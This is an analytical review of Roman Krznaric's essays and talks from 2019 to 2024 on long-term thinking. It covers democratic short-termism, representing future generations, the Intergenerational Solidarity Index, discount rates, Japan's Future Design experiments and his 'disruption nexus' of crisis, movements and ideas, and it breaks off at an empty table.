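# Roman Krznaric's essays and talks on long-term thinking, 2019 to 2024

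## The 2019 BBC Future essay and its author

Roman Krznaric, born in Sydney in 1970, is a social philosopher who writes for general readers about how ideas change societies. He took a doctorate in political science and taught in British universities. For nearly four years, from 2003 to 2006, he then ran a charity that set up conversations between strangers, a job he recalls in *Theodore Zeldin and The Oxford Muse* (2026), his obituary of the historian who hired him. His interest in other people's lives led to a book, *Empathy* (2014), and, according to the *About Roman* page of his website, the world's first Empathy Museum. He told Caspar Henderson, in *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking*, that *The Good Ancestor* (2020) grew partly from the question of how to feel empathy for people one can never talk to. In *History for Tomorrow* (2024), he searches the past thousand years for help with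 present crises.

Krznaric was still writing *The Good Ancestor* when BBC Future, the BBC's website for longer articles on science and ideas, published his essay on democracy on 18 March 2019. The essay was part of a series called "Deep Civilisation", which the editor Richard Fisher had opened by calling short-term thinking civilisation's biggest threat. According to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking and has Krznaric as a research fellow, the series aimed to stand back from the daily news cycle and consider what matters over many generations. Other contributors wrote about the collapse of civilisations, the evolution of religion and the history of technology.

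### Three causes of short-termism

*Why we need to reinvent democracy for the long-term* (Krznaric, 2019) begins with David Hume. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher traced the origin of government to a "narrowness of soul" that makes people prefer the present to the remote. Hume thought people could not cure this weakness, but could appoint rulers who had an immediate interest in the lasting good of the community. Krznaric reads this as a hope that representatives and parliaments would restrain our short-sightedness, but he thinks elected governments now spread it. He calls the result "political presentism", the political form of short-termism. Short-termism means deciding for near-term gain while giving little weight to later harm.

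Krznaric names three causes of short-term thinking in politics. The first is the electoral cycle. A politician facing re-election in four years gains little from pension reform or early schooling, whose benefits arrive long after the vote, but may gain a good deal from a tax cut. The second is special interests, above all corporations, which use campaign money and lobbying to secure early profits and leave the later costs to everyone else. The deepest cause, in Krznaric's view, is that future people have no rights in the system and, in most countries, nobody whose job is to speak for them. In *Does Democracy Need a Time Rebellion?* (2020) he called this a "temporal design flaw" that persists however a country arranges its elections or divides its powers.

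Economists have studied the electoral cycle more than the other causes the essay lists, and their results are less clear-cut than the essay implies. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen found in 2005 that governments ran up deficits before elections mainly in new democracies, where voters had little experience of the tactic. The essay's list also omits voters, whom Hume put first. In *Can Democracy Safeguard the Future?* (2021), the political scientist Graham Smith notes that many people regard the public's short-sightedness as a fundamental source of the problem. Smith thinks this is too simple, since what people say about future generations depends heavily on the setting in which they say it. If he is right, Krznaric can leave voters off his list, but only if someone creates settings that encourage them to consider future generations.

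Only the electoral cycle is unique to democracy. Lobbyists also lobby dictators, and future generations have no vote in one-party states either.

### Nobody's time

In the essay's best-known passage, Krznaric writes that we treat the future as "a distant colonial outpost devoid of people", a place to dump ecological damage, technological risk, nuclear waste and public debt. He singled out that sentence when he announced the essay in a blog post, *Have We Colonised The Future?* (2019). He based the metaphor on *terra nullius*, "nobody's land", the doctrine by which Britain took Australia as though its indigenous peoples had no claim to it. He calls our attitude today *tempus nullius*, "nobody's time". He told Henderson that the language of colonisation comes readily to someone brought up in Australia, and he credited Tim Flannery's book *The Future Eaters* with articulating the same metaphor.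 By September 2019 the American Alliance of Museums, in *Decolonizing the Future*, was quoting Krznaric's line that the citizens of tomorrow have no rights.

The metaphor of the future as an empty colony is accurate in one respect, because the people who will be harmed are absent and those present take their absence as permission. It is less accurate in others. *Terra nullius* falsely treated inhabited land as belonging to no one, whereas nobody yet lives in 2150. Colonists also mostly took, while each generation leaves things behind, including vaccines, railways and knowledge, and economists commonly assume that our descendants will be richer than we are. Whether the present is plundering the future therefore depends on how what it takes compares with what it leaves, and the metaphor omits what it leaves. On climate and species loss the balance is plausibly bad, since no amount of inherited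 wealth can bring back an extinct species. Public debt is a weaker example, because the heirs often inherit the government's bonds along with the obligation to repay them.

### Are future people disenfranchised?

Krznaric claims that democracies disenfranchise future generations in the same way as they once disenfranchised slaves and women. He adds that this had never occurred to him in a decade as a political scientist working on democratic government. He repeated the claim almost word for word in *Four Ways to Redesign Democracy for Future Generations* (2020), on the website Resilience.

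The exclusion of future people from politics resembles the past exclusion of slaves and women. A common principle of democratic theory is that people affected by a decision should have some say in it. Slaves and women had no say in the laws they lived under, just as people born in 2080 have no say in the climate they will inherit. In each case, voters can shift burdens onto people who cannot vote, and elections give them no reason to stop. The exclusion does not rest on a judgement that the excluded have weaker interests; a child in 2080 will need clean air as much as a child does now.

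The comparison of future people to women and slaves does not extend to the remedy. Women and slaves existed, so they could say what they wanted, refuse what others offered them, organise, and eventually vote. Part of the wrong done to them was the insult of ignoring people who could speak. Future people can do none of this, and they cannot consent to a policy or dismiss a representative who gets them wrong. There is also no fixed electorate, because which people will exist, and how many, depends partly on the decisions being made. Krznaric half concedes the point in the Resilience article, where he observes that the unborn cannot throw themselves in front of the King's horse like a suffragette. He offers this as a measure of their helplessness, but it is equally a sign that their case is different in kind.

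The history of women's suffrage makes the comparison even more awkward. Opponents argued that women didn't need the vote because their husbands and fathers already voted with their interests in mind. Suffragists rejected this representation by proxy, but the unborn can't be represented any other way.

Krznaric could reply by dropping "in the same way" and keeping the rest of his claim. Young children and people in a coma cannot vote or instruct a lawyer either, but they still have interests, and courts appoint guardians to protect them. According to the Institute of Development Studies, people who are not alive can take part only through indirect representation, and the options range from reserved seats in parliament to an ombudsman who can revise or veto decisions. A guardian would hardly have to guess at future people's basic needs, such as a tolerable climate and safe water. The more modest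 claim that future people have interests which democracies leave unrepresented is defensible, and it is enough to support most of what Krznaric proposes.

It does not remove the difficulty of checking the guardian. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), from the office that speaks for future people in Wales, opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an imagined ten-year-old living in 2050. She thanks the present generation for its boldness and reports that the air is clean. The device is charming, but a character invented for the office's own report would not criticise the commissioner. Krznaric sees the problem, and in the Resilience article he asks why teenage climate strikers should have to rely on adult proxies. An easy answer for teenagers is to let them vote at sixteen, but there is no equivalent for the unborn.

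### The case for a despot

If elections cause short-sightedness, one response is to do without them. Martin Rees, a British astronomer and co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote in his column *If I ruled the world* (2014) that "only an enlightened despot" could push through the measures this century needs. His despot would insure more heavily against worst-case climate change and set up a vast sovereign wealth fund to pay for infrastructure and research. Rees's diagnosis is close to Krznaric's, as he too complains that getting re-elected trumps almost everything. When Krznaric asked him at a public event whether the despot was a joke, Rees replied that he had been "semi-serious" and pointed to China's huge investment in solar power.

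In the essay, Krznaric hopes that democracy can be redesigned, and he gives two reasons not to rely on benign dictators. He says that dictators seldom stay benign, citing China's human rights record, and that authoritarian governments don't plan better than democracies. Sweden, he writes, generated almost 60% of its electricity from renewable sources without a despot, compared with 26% in China.

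Both shares have risen since. In 2024 renewables supplied roughly 70% of Sweden's electricity and a little over a third of China's, so Sweden still ranks higher. But the comparison is a weak test of foresight. Sweden had dammed most of its big rivers before 1980, and hydropower still provides the largest part of its renewable electricity. China nearly doubled its renewable output between 2018 and 2024 while its total demand for electricity grew very fast, and it now builds more wind and solar capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Rees was talking about the power to push things through, which a percentage barely measures. Krznaric could answer that China still gets about three fifths of its electricity from fossil fuels and Sweden almost none, but two countries are too few to settle anything about two systems of government.

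He seems to have felt this himself, because the following year he brought better evidence. In an article for openDemocracy, *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less*, he accused admirers of China and Singapore of cherry-picking and turned to the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which covers 122 countries. Its maker, the interdisciplinary scientist Jamie McQuilkin, defines solidarity as investments or sacrifices intended to benefit future generations. The *About the Index* page of Roman Krznaric's website gives the recipe. There are three indicators in each of three groups:

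- environmental: change in forest cover, economic output per unit of carbon footprint, and the share of energy from renewable and nuclear sources;
- economic: wealth inequality, the current account balance, and net savings adjusted for such things as the depletion of resources;
- social: pupils per primary teacher, child mortality compared with what the country's income would predict, and the birth rate, with 1.8 children per woman as the ideal.

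McQuilkin takes the ordinary average within each group and then the geometric mean of the three group scores, so that a country cannot fully make up for a ruined environment with good schools. Last comes a penalty for producing fossil fuels. Writing *E*, *C* and *S* for the environmental, economic and social scores, and *p* for the fossil fuel score out of 100, the index is

(*E* × *C* × *S*)^(1/3) × (*p*/100)^0.1

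The small exponent keeps the penalty mild. A country with a fossil fuel score of 50 loses about 7% of its total, and one with a score of 1 loses a little over a third.

Krznaric and McQuilkin then compared each country's 2019 result with its score for liberal democracy from V-Dem, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg, and split both scales at the midpoint. Krznaric reports in the openDemocracy article that the 60 democracies averaged 60 points on the index and the 62 autocracies averaged 42. Three quarters of the democracies fell in the long-term half, compared with 37% of the autocracies. Democracies made up 21 of the 25 highest-scoring countries, and autocracies made up 21 of the 25 lowest.

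That large gap refutes the crude belief that autocracies in general look further ahead, but it does not show that democracy produces foresight. Rich countries are more often democratic, and they can also more easily hire teachers and save. In the first version of the index, income per head alone predicted 22% of the variation. Krznaric does not report the first check one would want, a comparison of democracies and autocracies at the same level of income. The index is also defined in terms of intentions but measures outcomes, which depend partly on rivers, banking crises and old habits.

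The rankings also depend on how they are calculated. Norway came first in the original version but 26th in the revised one, which included a penalty for oil and gas. Iceland had ranked worst among the Nordic countries because of its financial collapse, but in the revised version it was one of the best in the world. McQuilkin had also replaced carbon footprint per person with output per unit of footprint, which tends to favor rich, efficient economies over poor ones that emit little.

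China came 25th. Krznaric presents this as a failure to reach the top tier, but it put China just above Norway and Germany and far above Britain (45th) and the United States (62nd). By Krznaric's preferred measure, Rees had picked a fairly good example. Krznaric can still say, as he does, that China is an exception among autocracies, and that anyone who installs a despot is more likely to get one of the others. More recent writing on China supports both men. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) reports "stunning results" under the party, including a first appearance in the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, and describes how the party increasingly keeps control through facial recognition and algorithms.

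### What became of the examples

Krznaric's main reply to Rees was that democracies can reform themselves, and he listed places that had started to do so. How those places have fared since 2019 is a fair test of his optimism.

Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and the parliament elected in 2023 appointed it again. Krznaric writes in the essay that the committee's 17 members scrutinise legislation for its effects on future generations. This overstates the committee's role, since it seldom handles bills. In the Resilience article, he later described its work more accurately as long-term scenario planning on technology, employment and the environment.

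Israel went further, but with less success. From 2001 to 2006 it had a commissioner for future generations who could demand information about bills and time to comment on them, which amounted to a power to delay them. Members of the Knesset thought this was too much power, so they appointed no successor and abolished the office in 2010.

The Welsh commissioner is the example that has lasted best. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 created the post, and Sophie Howe, who held it when Krznaric wrote, was pressing public bodies to look at least thirty years ahead. *BBC Future at Hay Festival* (2019), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, records a discussion that year in which she, Krznaric and Rees took part. Howe opposed a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped the scheme in June 2019. Under her successor, Derek Walker, the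 office's work for 2026 includes *Section 20 Review*, from Future Generations Wales. The review falls under the part of the Act that lets the commissioner examine how a public body weighs long-term effects and make recommendations, which the body must follow unless it has good reason not to. *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, also from Future Generations Wales, followed in November 2026.

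In October 2026, ahead of another government announcement on the M4 motorway, Walker issued a warning through Future Generations Wales headlined *Don't take Wales backwards*. A commissioner can help win an argument with one government and have to start again with the next. Krznaric had already written in his 2020 Resilience article that Howe had little direct power beyond naming and shaming, and he backed a campaign for a UK-wide commissioner with legal force. The Israeli case should make that campaign cautious, because the Israeli body was the only one of these three that could hold up legislation and the only one that legislators closed. Three cases prove nothing, but it is easy to see why a parliament would tolerate an adviser for longer than a body that can delay its laws.

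The essay put some hope in courts, which are harder for politicians to abolish. Our Children's Trust, a non-profit law firm in the United States, was backing 21 young people who had sued the federal government in 2015 for a right to a stable climate. The case, *Juliana v. United States*, never reached trial. According to the ABA Journal's *Climate change case that 'ignited a movement'*, a federal appeals court threw it out in 2020, holding that the young people should take their complaint to the political branches. In 2024 the same court found that a revised suit had not fixed the plaintiffs' lack of standing, which requires an injury that a court can remedy. Our Children's Trust reports in *March 24, 2025* that the case ended on that day, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. The Justice Department (2025) complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had "tied up the United States in litigation"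 for nearly a decade.

The same firm has had more success at state level. Justia's *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Appeal in Climate Change Lawsuit* cites *Held v. State*, in which Montana's highest court upheld a right to a livable climate, and a settlement that commits Hawaii to decarbonise its transport system by 2045. Both states' constitutions include an explicit right to a healthy environment, which the federal constitution lacks. This supports Krznaric's later proposal to write the rights of future generations into constitutional law, although in the first version of the index, countries whose constitutions mention future generations scored no better than the rest. Such a clause seems to need somebody willing to sue to enforce it. The plaintiffs in *Juliana*, *Held* and the Hawaiian case were living young citizens who sued over their own injuries, so these cases leave the legal standing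 of the unborn largely unchanged.

The most radical example was a proposal from the Canadian ecologist David Suzuki to replace elected politicians with an assembly of ordinary citizens chosen by lot, much as jurors are. Canada has not tried it. A milder version has spread, the citizens' assembly, in which a group chosen by lot hears evidence, deliberates and usually only makes recommendations. Ireland's 2016 assembly prepared the way for the referendum that legalised abortion, and Britain's Parliament commissioned an assembly on reaching net-zero emissions. Krznaric told Henderson that "all the evidence" shows such assemblies to be much better at long-term policy than politicians. That claim is too strong, since the Irish success concerned a question about the present. Smith, whose research Krznaric relies on, argues more carefully that people can take a longer view when an exercise is structured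 to prompt it. In Japan's Future Design meetings, for example, which the essay also describes, residents plan their town as if they already lived in its future. Without such prompting, an assembly's members may be as short-sighted as anyone else.

Krznaric has since proposed two ways to change the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. In the Resilience article of 2020, he wanted it to become a "House of the Future", modelled on the Japanese meetings, to consider the legacies of laws. Writing for the Big Issue around the publication of *History for Tomorrow*, he called instead for a "House of Citizens" chosen by lot. The second plan is simpler and easier to defend as democracy, but it drops the explicit duty to people not yet born, which addressed the third of his three causes.

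The European Union has recently tried weak forms of both of his favourite devices. In December 2024 Glenn Micallef became the first European commissioner with intergenerational fairness in his title, though his portfolio also covers youth, culture and sport. In autumn 2025 the Commission brought together about 150 citizens, chosen by lot from the member states, to make non-binding recommendations for a strategy on intergenerational fairness.

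## The 2020 talks and interviews: TED, the RSA and the Future Design example

In October 2020 Krznaric took the argument of the BBC essay to TED, the American organisation that films short talks on ideas. TED was launching a climate campaign called Countdown, and *Countdown Session 5* (2020) lists him in the closing session with Pope Francis and Sophie Howe, the Welsh commissioner. His talk, "How to be a good ancestor", opens, like the essay, with the complaint that we have colonised the future. He says that future people have no political rights and no influence in markets. He calls this an injustice and conveys its scale by counting the people it affects.

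### Nearly seven trillion people

Krznaric compares the 7.7 billion people then alive with the 100 billion who lived and died in the past 50,000 years and the nearly seven trillion who will be born in the next 50,000. In *Six ways to think long term*, an essay for the Long Now Foundation, he attributes the calculation to Richard Fisher, the editor of the BBC series. Fisher's figure is 6.75 trillion, or 135 million births a year, and assumes that this century's birth rate continues.

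The figure of 135 million births a year is about right for the present. The United Nations estimated roughly 132 million births in 2024, but its main projection falls to about 110 million a year by 2100. Fisher's calculation holds the number of births constant, not the birth rate. If people live to 80, 135 million births a year sustain a population of 10.8 billion. The calculation therefore implies that humanity grows by about a third and then stays that size for about nine times as long as cities have existed.

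Other assumptions give very different totals. Our World in Data arrives at 100 trillion future people, with slightly fewer births per year than Fisher, by assuming that we last another 800,000 years, as a typical mammal species might. Cairns (2024), in *Health care in for a 'roller coaster ride'*, expects falling fertility to shrink the world's population dramatically over the next few hundred years. If women everywhere settled at 1.5 children each, when a stable population needs about 2.1, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. If the first generation numbered four billion, all generations together would total 4 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 14 billion people, nearly 500 times fewer than Fisher's total. This is no better as a forecast, because nobody knows what families will want in the year 2400. The United Nations University nevertheless repeats the 6.75 trillion as a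 plain estimate.

Krznaric's moral argument does not depend on the number of future people. If leaving a drowned city to the people of 2150 is wrong, it is wrong because of what happens to them, however many others come later. The large number may even weaken his case. By Fisher's calculation, 98% of future people will be born more than a thousand years from now, and we have very little idea how to help them. The horizon of 30 to 50 years that Krznaric recommends to members of Parliament covers about one in a thousand future people. He describes the argument from numbers as utilitarian, but his complaint about injustice concerns rights, which do not get stronger as more people hold them.

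Krznaric has a better argument that needs only one person. In 2021, on the books podcast Two Pages with MBS, he described a workshop in a field in south-west England where he had to shut his eyes and picture his ten-year-old daughter at her ninetieth birthday party. In the scene, she notices a photograph of her dead father and tells the guests what he left to her and to the world. He then had to write her speech. He realised that she could easily be alive in 2100, and that the distant future was "an intimate family fact". The exercise extends only to people one can picture, perhaps to the end of the next century, but that is already much further ahead than most policy extends.

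### Time rebels

Krznaric calls people who work on behalf of future generations "time rebels." His examples in the TED talk include the young plaintiffs of Our Children's Trust, campaigners who have won legal personhood for rivers, and the Scottish artist Katie Paterson. For Paterson's *Future Library*, a writer deposits an unread work every year until 2114, when all of them will be printed on paper from a forest planted for the purpose. In FUTURES Podcast's *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, released in August 2020, he also counted Black Lives Matter and the transhumanists, who hope to enhance humans with technology. He thought the time rebels were as significant as the movements that led to the French Revolution.

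He admits that they do not see themselves as one movement, and says he would love to bring them all into one room. They include people who want to slow economic growth and people who want to upload their brains, who agree on little except that the future matters, and most political programmes could claim that too. In response, Krznaric cites the historian Tony Wrigley's observation that Adam Smith lived through the beginnings of the Industrial Revolution without noticing it, and hopes that we are overlooking a transformation in the same way. We may be, but the same reasoning would make any scattered set of small projects seem important, including those that come to nothing.

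Krznaric counts his own family among the rebels. Teenagers across Europe had asked relatives to give them their votes in the 2019 European elections, and he and his partner did the same for their 11-year-old twins in the British general election that December. The family debated the party manifestos, and the twins told their parents how to vote. He assures the TED audience that the twins did not simply copy their parents' opinions.

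The gift shows that children can assess a manifesto, but it did not add any votes, because two adults gave up theirs. The adults were also free to ignore the children's instructions in the polling booth. In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny proposed more systematically that parents should cast extra votes on behalf of their children. This would shift elections towards people with more years ahead of them, but it would still leave out those not yet born.

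### Six ways of thinking long-term

Krznaric was also a regular guest of the RSA (Royal Society of Arts), a British charity that promotes social change. RSA's *Roman Krznaric on Thinking Long-Term* (2020) is a 41-minute recording of an online event that July. The organisers cited the climate crisis and the next pandemic in advertising it. Matthew Taylor, then the RSA's chief executive, interviewed him for a series in which each guest offered one big idea for life after the crisis, though Krznaric's idea does not appear in the published notes. In September he joined Howe on a panel about putting long-termism into practice. The panel was part of Serpentine Galleries' *The Long Time Sessions* (2020), on which the RSA collaborated.

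The remaining records of the later RSA events are mainly advertisements. RSA's *How to think long-term in a short-term world*, for an evening event in October 2020, promises an argument that our inability to think long-term is a greater challenge than climate change, inequality or terrorism. This ranking is odd, since Krznaric worries about short-termism mainly because it prevents us from dealing with such problems. In 2021 he opened "Re-claiming the Future", a series of eight online events, with a session called *Time is running out*. Later sessions covered futures thinking and Indigenous ideas of time (RSA, 2021; RSA, *Speculation, learnings and long-term visioning*, 2021). In slides on the Climate Change Solutions website, the leader of the RSA's Sustainability Network says that Krznaric's book inspired the series, which he hoped would help shape a new RSA programme.

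The October advertisement refers to "seven" ways of changing our outlook, but Krznaric lists six in the Long Now essay. The summary of his October talk for the Long Now Foundation, *Becoming a Better Ancestor* (2020), includes the same "cognitive toolkit".

- **Deep-time humility:** remember that human history is an eyeblink in the history of the Earth, and that we have endangered in two centuries what took billions of years to evolve.
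- **Legacy mindset:** aim to be remembered well by strangers in the future, as well as by one's own children.
- **Intergenerational justice:** ask what we owe to later people, for example by considering the seventh generation ahead, as some Native American peoples do.
- **Cathedral thinking:** begin projects that will outlast us, such as London's Victorian sewers.
- **Holistic forecasting:** map several paths for civilisation as a whole, which Krznaric labels breakdown, reform and transformation.
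- **Transcendent goal:** give all this a purpose, which for him is to live within the means of one planet.

He contrasts these with six drivers of short-termism: digital distraction, the clock, speculative capitalism, elections, the uncertainty of a networked world, and the pursuit of endless growth. He puts the minimum for long-term thinking at a hundred years, but in a later interview, Earth4All's *Decolonising future generations through long-term thinking*, he says that in practice people don't need to look that far ahead.

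Two items on the list, justice and the goal of one-planet living, give long-term thinking a purpose. Without them, the other four are only techniques. Cathedral thinking can serve bad ends as well as good ones, and Krznaric himself points out that Hitler wanted a Thousand Year Reich and that a head of Goldman Sachs boasted of being "long-term greedy". Forecasting can also serve bad ends, as can the wish to leave a legacy if the wrong people are meant to remember it. Krznaric has found legacy the most useful for persuading people. He told Two Pages with MBS that members of Parliament from every party understood it, as did the heads of large energy companies.

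He gave those executives the example of Ørsted, formerly the Danish state oil and gas company, which planned to go from 85% fossil fuels to 85% renewables in 30 years and did it in about ten. That is encouraging, but such a short project is a weak example of cathedral thinking.

### Future Design

Krznaric's favourite time rebels are in Japan, where the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, of Kochi University of Technology, founded Future Design to give future people a voice in present decisions. Krznaric says the seventh-generation principle directly inspired it. In the version he describes at TED, residents meet to plan their town. Half speak as themselves, and the other half put on ceremonial robes and speak as residents of 2060, imagining that they are their present age in that year. According to Krznaric, the robed participants consistently favour more ambitious plans for things like health care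 and the climate.

That was already an older format. In a footnote to *Does Democracy Need a Time Rebellion?*, which came out the same month, Krznaric notes that the two groups had tended to clash, and that more recent meetings have a single group in which everyone speaks first as a present resident and then as a future one. He was still describing two groups when he spoke to Earth4All. Having two groups makes it possible to compare people who imagined the future with people who did not, but when everyone does both in turn, views may shift simply because the participants have talked for longer.

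The first trials began in 2015 in Yahaba, a town of fewer than 30,000 people in northern Japan. Keishiro Hara and colleagues studied them and reported that more than half of the measures the two sides agreed on had come from the "residents of 2060". In 2019 the mayor opened a Future Strategy Office to apply the method across the town's business. Krznaric writes that discussions of Yahaba's decaying water system led to an agreement to raise water rates by 6%. He also writes that Kyoto and Japan's Ministry of Finance have taken up the method.

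There is no matching town that planned without the robes to compare with Yahaba, so a laboratory experiment provides a better test. Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues devised a game in which groups of three played in sequence, each group standing for a generation. A group had ten minutes to choose between two options. Option A paid 3,600 yen to share and option B paid 2,700, but choosing A also cut both of the next group's payments by 900 yen. In some groups, one of the three members represented future generations. According to *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes*, 28% of ordinary groups chose the sustainable option B, compared with 60% of groups with a representative.

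That is a large effect, and the money was real, though B cost each player only about 300 yen. Its cause is less clear. A player told to speak for the future can guess what the experimenters want to see, and the other two may find it embarrassing to overrule him, although four groups in ten did.

Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) tested something closer to the newer, single-group meetings in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*. Participants played alone, so that no colleague could shame them. In each of 36 situations, a player could take a payment *X* and impose an irreversible cost *D* on later players, or accept *X* − *D* and impose none. Players became more selfish when their predecessors had been selfish and when *X* was small relative to *D*, which is when sustainability was most at risk. Some players had to imagine being the next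 player and say what they would ask of the current one, then return to their own position to decide. This largely prevented the selfish choice in the situations where sustainability was most at risk.

In the games, participants' choices determined what they received, whereas town meetings mostly make recommendations and the council then decides. Yahaba's water rates are therefore the most interesting result, because residents accepted an increase they would have to pay themselves. On a monthly bill of 4,000 yen, a 6% increase is 240 yen, about as much as participants gave up in Kamijo's laboratory. But many Japanese towns with ageing pipes and shrinking populations have raised their water rates in recent years without imagining 2060, so it is unclear whether Yahaba would have done so anyway.

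A much larger experiment gives more reason for caution. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested eleven short exercises on some 59,000 people in 63 countries. In one, which resembles Krznaric's birthday party, participants wrote a letter for a child to read as an adult in about 2055, saying how they wanted to be remembered. This exercise raised support for climate policy more than any other, but by only 2.6%. None of the eleven got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting real trees, and several made them do less. The Japanese meetings may well do more, because they last much longer than it takes to write a letter and people talk to their neighbours in them. Still, it seems easier to change what people support than to get them to accept more tedium or inconvenience.

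Krznaric presented these ideas to Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss in September 2022. His slides, *How to Be a Good Ancestor*, include a calculation by Fisher and a statement of the seventh-generation principle by Oren Lyons, an Onondaga chief. The following year the assembly recommended a referendum on environmental rights, including rights for future generations. His talk was one of many, so the recommendation can hardly be credited to it, and politicians still had to decide whether to hold the referendum.

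### What a pound is worth in 2070

Krznaric writes that imagining 2060 lowers people's "discount rate". Economists use the term for the rate at which a cost or benefit loses weight as it recedes into the future. At a constant rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years counts today as

*B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

The British Treasury's basic discount rate is 3.5%. At that rate, a benefit of £1 million counts as about £179,000 if it arrives in 50 years and £32,000 if it arrives in 100. Krznaric told the FUTURES Podcast that governments use discounting to judge projects such as tidal power and basically ignore benefits more than 50 years ahead. He called this "gross intergenerational injustice".

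This misdescribes the Treasury's rules. Since 2003 the Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, has applied lower rates to more distant years. When Krznaric spoke, the rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% up to year 125, with further falls to 1%. The 2022 edition uses the same schedule. At these rates, the £1 million counts as £197,000 after 50 years and £51,000 after 100. If a scheme yielded the same benefit every year for ever, about a quarter of its total value would come after year 50.

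He is more accurate about how officials use the manual. The Green Book suggests an appraisal period of ten years for many policies and up to 60 for buildings and infrastructure. It allows longer periods for problems such as nuclear waste and climate change. But an official who stops at year 60 gives everything afterwards a weight of zero, whatever the discount rate.

Krznaric also objects to the reasoning behind the rate. Economists say that later generations will be richer and better equipped, and he replies that no amount of money can reverse the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. The Treasury's 3.5% consists of half a point for impatience, one point for the risk that some catastrophe wipes out the benefits, and two points for expected economic growth. Frank Ramsey, who founded this branch of economics in 1928, also objected to discounting for impatience. He thought that giving less weight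 to later enjoyments came from "weakness of the imagination", and Saijo's robes are meant to correct much the same weakness.

The growth component is harder to dismiss. If people in 2120 are several times richer than we are, an extra pound will do less for them than for a poor family now, and saying so doesn't treat their welfare as less important. An economist can accept this and still agree with Krznaric about Greenland. As unspoiled nature becomes scarcer and people richer, its value should rise, and if it rises by 3.5% a year, this cancels out the discounting. The Green Book makes a similar allowance for health, where the discount rate starts at only 1.5%, because a year of life is worth no less to a rich person. But someone must still put a price on an ice sheet that has no substitute, and Krznaric's objection still has force there.

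Giving up discounting altogether would create a different injustice, because a benefit of £1 a year for ever would add up to an infinite sum and could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, including the poorest. Most economists want a lower rate instead. In a survey of nearly 200 specialists that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, the median recommendation was 2%. At that rate, £1 million a century from now counts as £138,000 today, more than four times its value at 3.5%. It is also easier to persuade a finance ministry to lower the rate than to abolish discounting.

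### From time to place

Towards the end of the TED talk, after asking his audience to think in centuries, Krznaric says that the secret is to look beyond time and care for places. He takes the idea from Janine Benyus, an American writer who popularised biomimicry, the practice of copying nature's designs. She asks how other species have survived for 10,000 generations or more. Her answer, as he repeats it in *Roman Krznaric talks to Huw Morris about his latest book*, is that they take care of the place that will take care of their offspring, "by knowing not to foul the nest".

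As a biological claim, this gives other species too much credit. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. With no predators, they multiplied to about 6,000, ate up the lichen they depended on, and had dwindled to 42 by 1966. Animals usually stay within their limits because hunger, disease and predators keep them there, and the species we admire today are only those that have survived so far.

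It is better as advice, and it avoids several of the difficulties above. People can see whether a river is clean without knowing how many people will live in 50,000 years or at what rate to discount them. A restored wetland also benefits people alive now as well as future generations. Krznaric urges his listeners to fall in love with rivers and mountains, and people do seem to fight harder for a river they know than for the world of 2120.

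People who love a particular hillside may also fight for the view, and they have stopped a good many wind farms. In the Long Now essay, Krznaric is concerned with the whole Earth, and he borrows a test from the economist Herman Daly: we should use nothing faster than the Earth can replace it, and produce no more waste than it can absorb. He cites the Global Footprint Network's estimate that we use the equivalent of 1.6 Earths a year. Carbon dioxide makes up about 60% of that footprint and does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a town could look after its own river perfectly and still harm the planet.

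## The 2024 essays and talks: how crises lead to change

In 2020 Krznaric was trying to get people to care about the future, but by 2024 he was more concerned with getting governments to act quickly. In *The disruption nexus*, an essay for the online magazine Aeon that draws on *History for Tomorrow*, he admits that some twenty years ago he thought disasters might prompt us to act, for example if hurricanes struck Shanghai and New York in the same week as the Thames flooded central London. He now thinks he was mistaken, because governments have too many reasons not to act, from lobbying by fossil fuel companies to their own fear of giving up economic growth.

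### The wrong kind of crisis

Krznaric therefore searched history for occasions when governments had acted fast, and found them in four settings: war, disaster, revolution and what he calls disruption. War is the most common. After Pearl Harbor the United States banned the manufacture of private cars, rationed petrol to three gallons a week and eventually raised the top rate of income tax to 94%. When floods killed almost 2,000 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the Dutch government responded with the Delta Works, flood defences that cost the equivalent of 20% of GDP. Krznaric also includes the pandemic, when a Conservative government in Britain closed businesses and paid the wages of millions.

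Krznaric's examples of revolution are Cuba, where in 1961 a quarter of a million volunteers taught 700,000 people to read, and China, where the Communists gave landlords' fields to poor peasants. He leaves out the killing of landlords, which many historians estimate took a million or more lives. Resident Judge's *‘History for Tomorrow’ by Roman Krznaric* (2025), a review on an Australian blog, calls Chinese land reform "not a good example".

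Krznaric calls climate change "the wrong kind of crisis" because it fits none of these three settings. There is no foreign enemy and no revolution under way, and governments need to act before the worst happens. The Dutch acted only after the sea came in, although their engineers had given warnings for years and plans for the Delta Works already existed. Nobody had to march for those plans, so a big enough shock and a ready design can apparently bring change without a protest movement. Krznaric's fourth setting, disruption, is meant for smaller or slower crises.

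### Testing the triangle

Krznaric draws the "disruption nexus" as a triangle whose corners are crisis, movements and ideas. Movements amplify a crisis that powerful people would rather ignore. He quotes Naomi Klein's remark that slavery wasn't a crisis for British and American elites until abolitionists turned it into one. The crisis discredits old ideas and makes people look for new ones. Here he cites Milton Friedman's view that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Ideas also inspire movements. Krznaric claims that rapid change is most likely when all three are present, and he discusses five main cases.

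| Case | Crisis | Movement | Ideas | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
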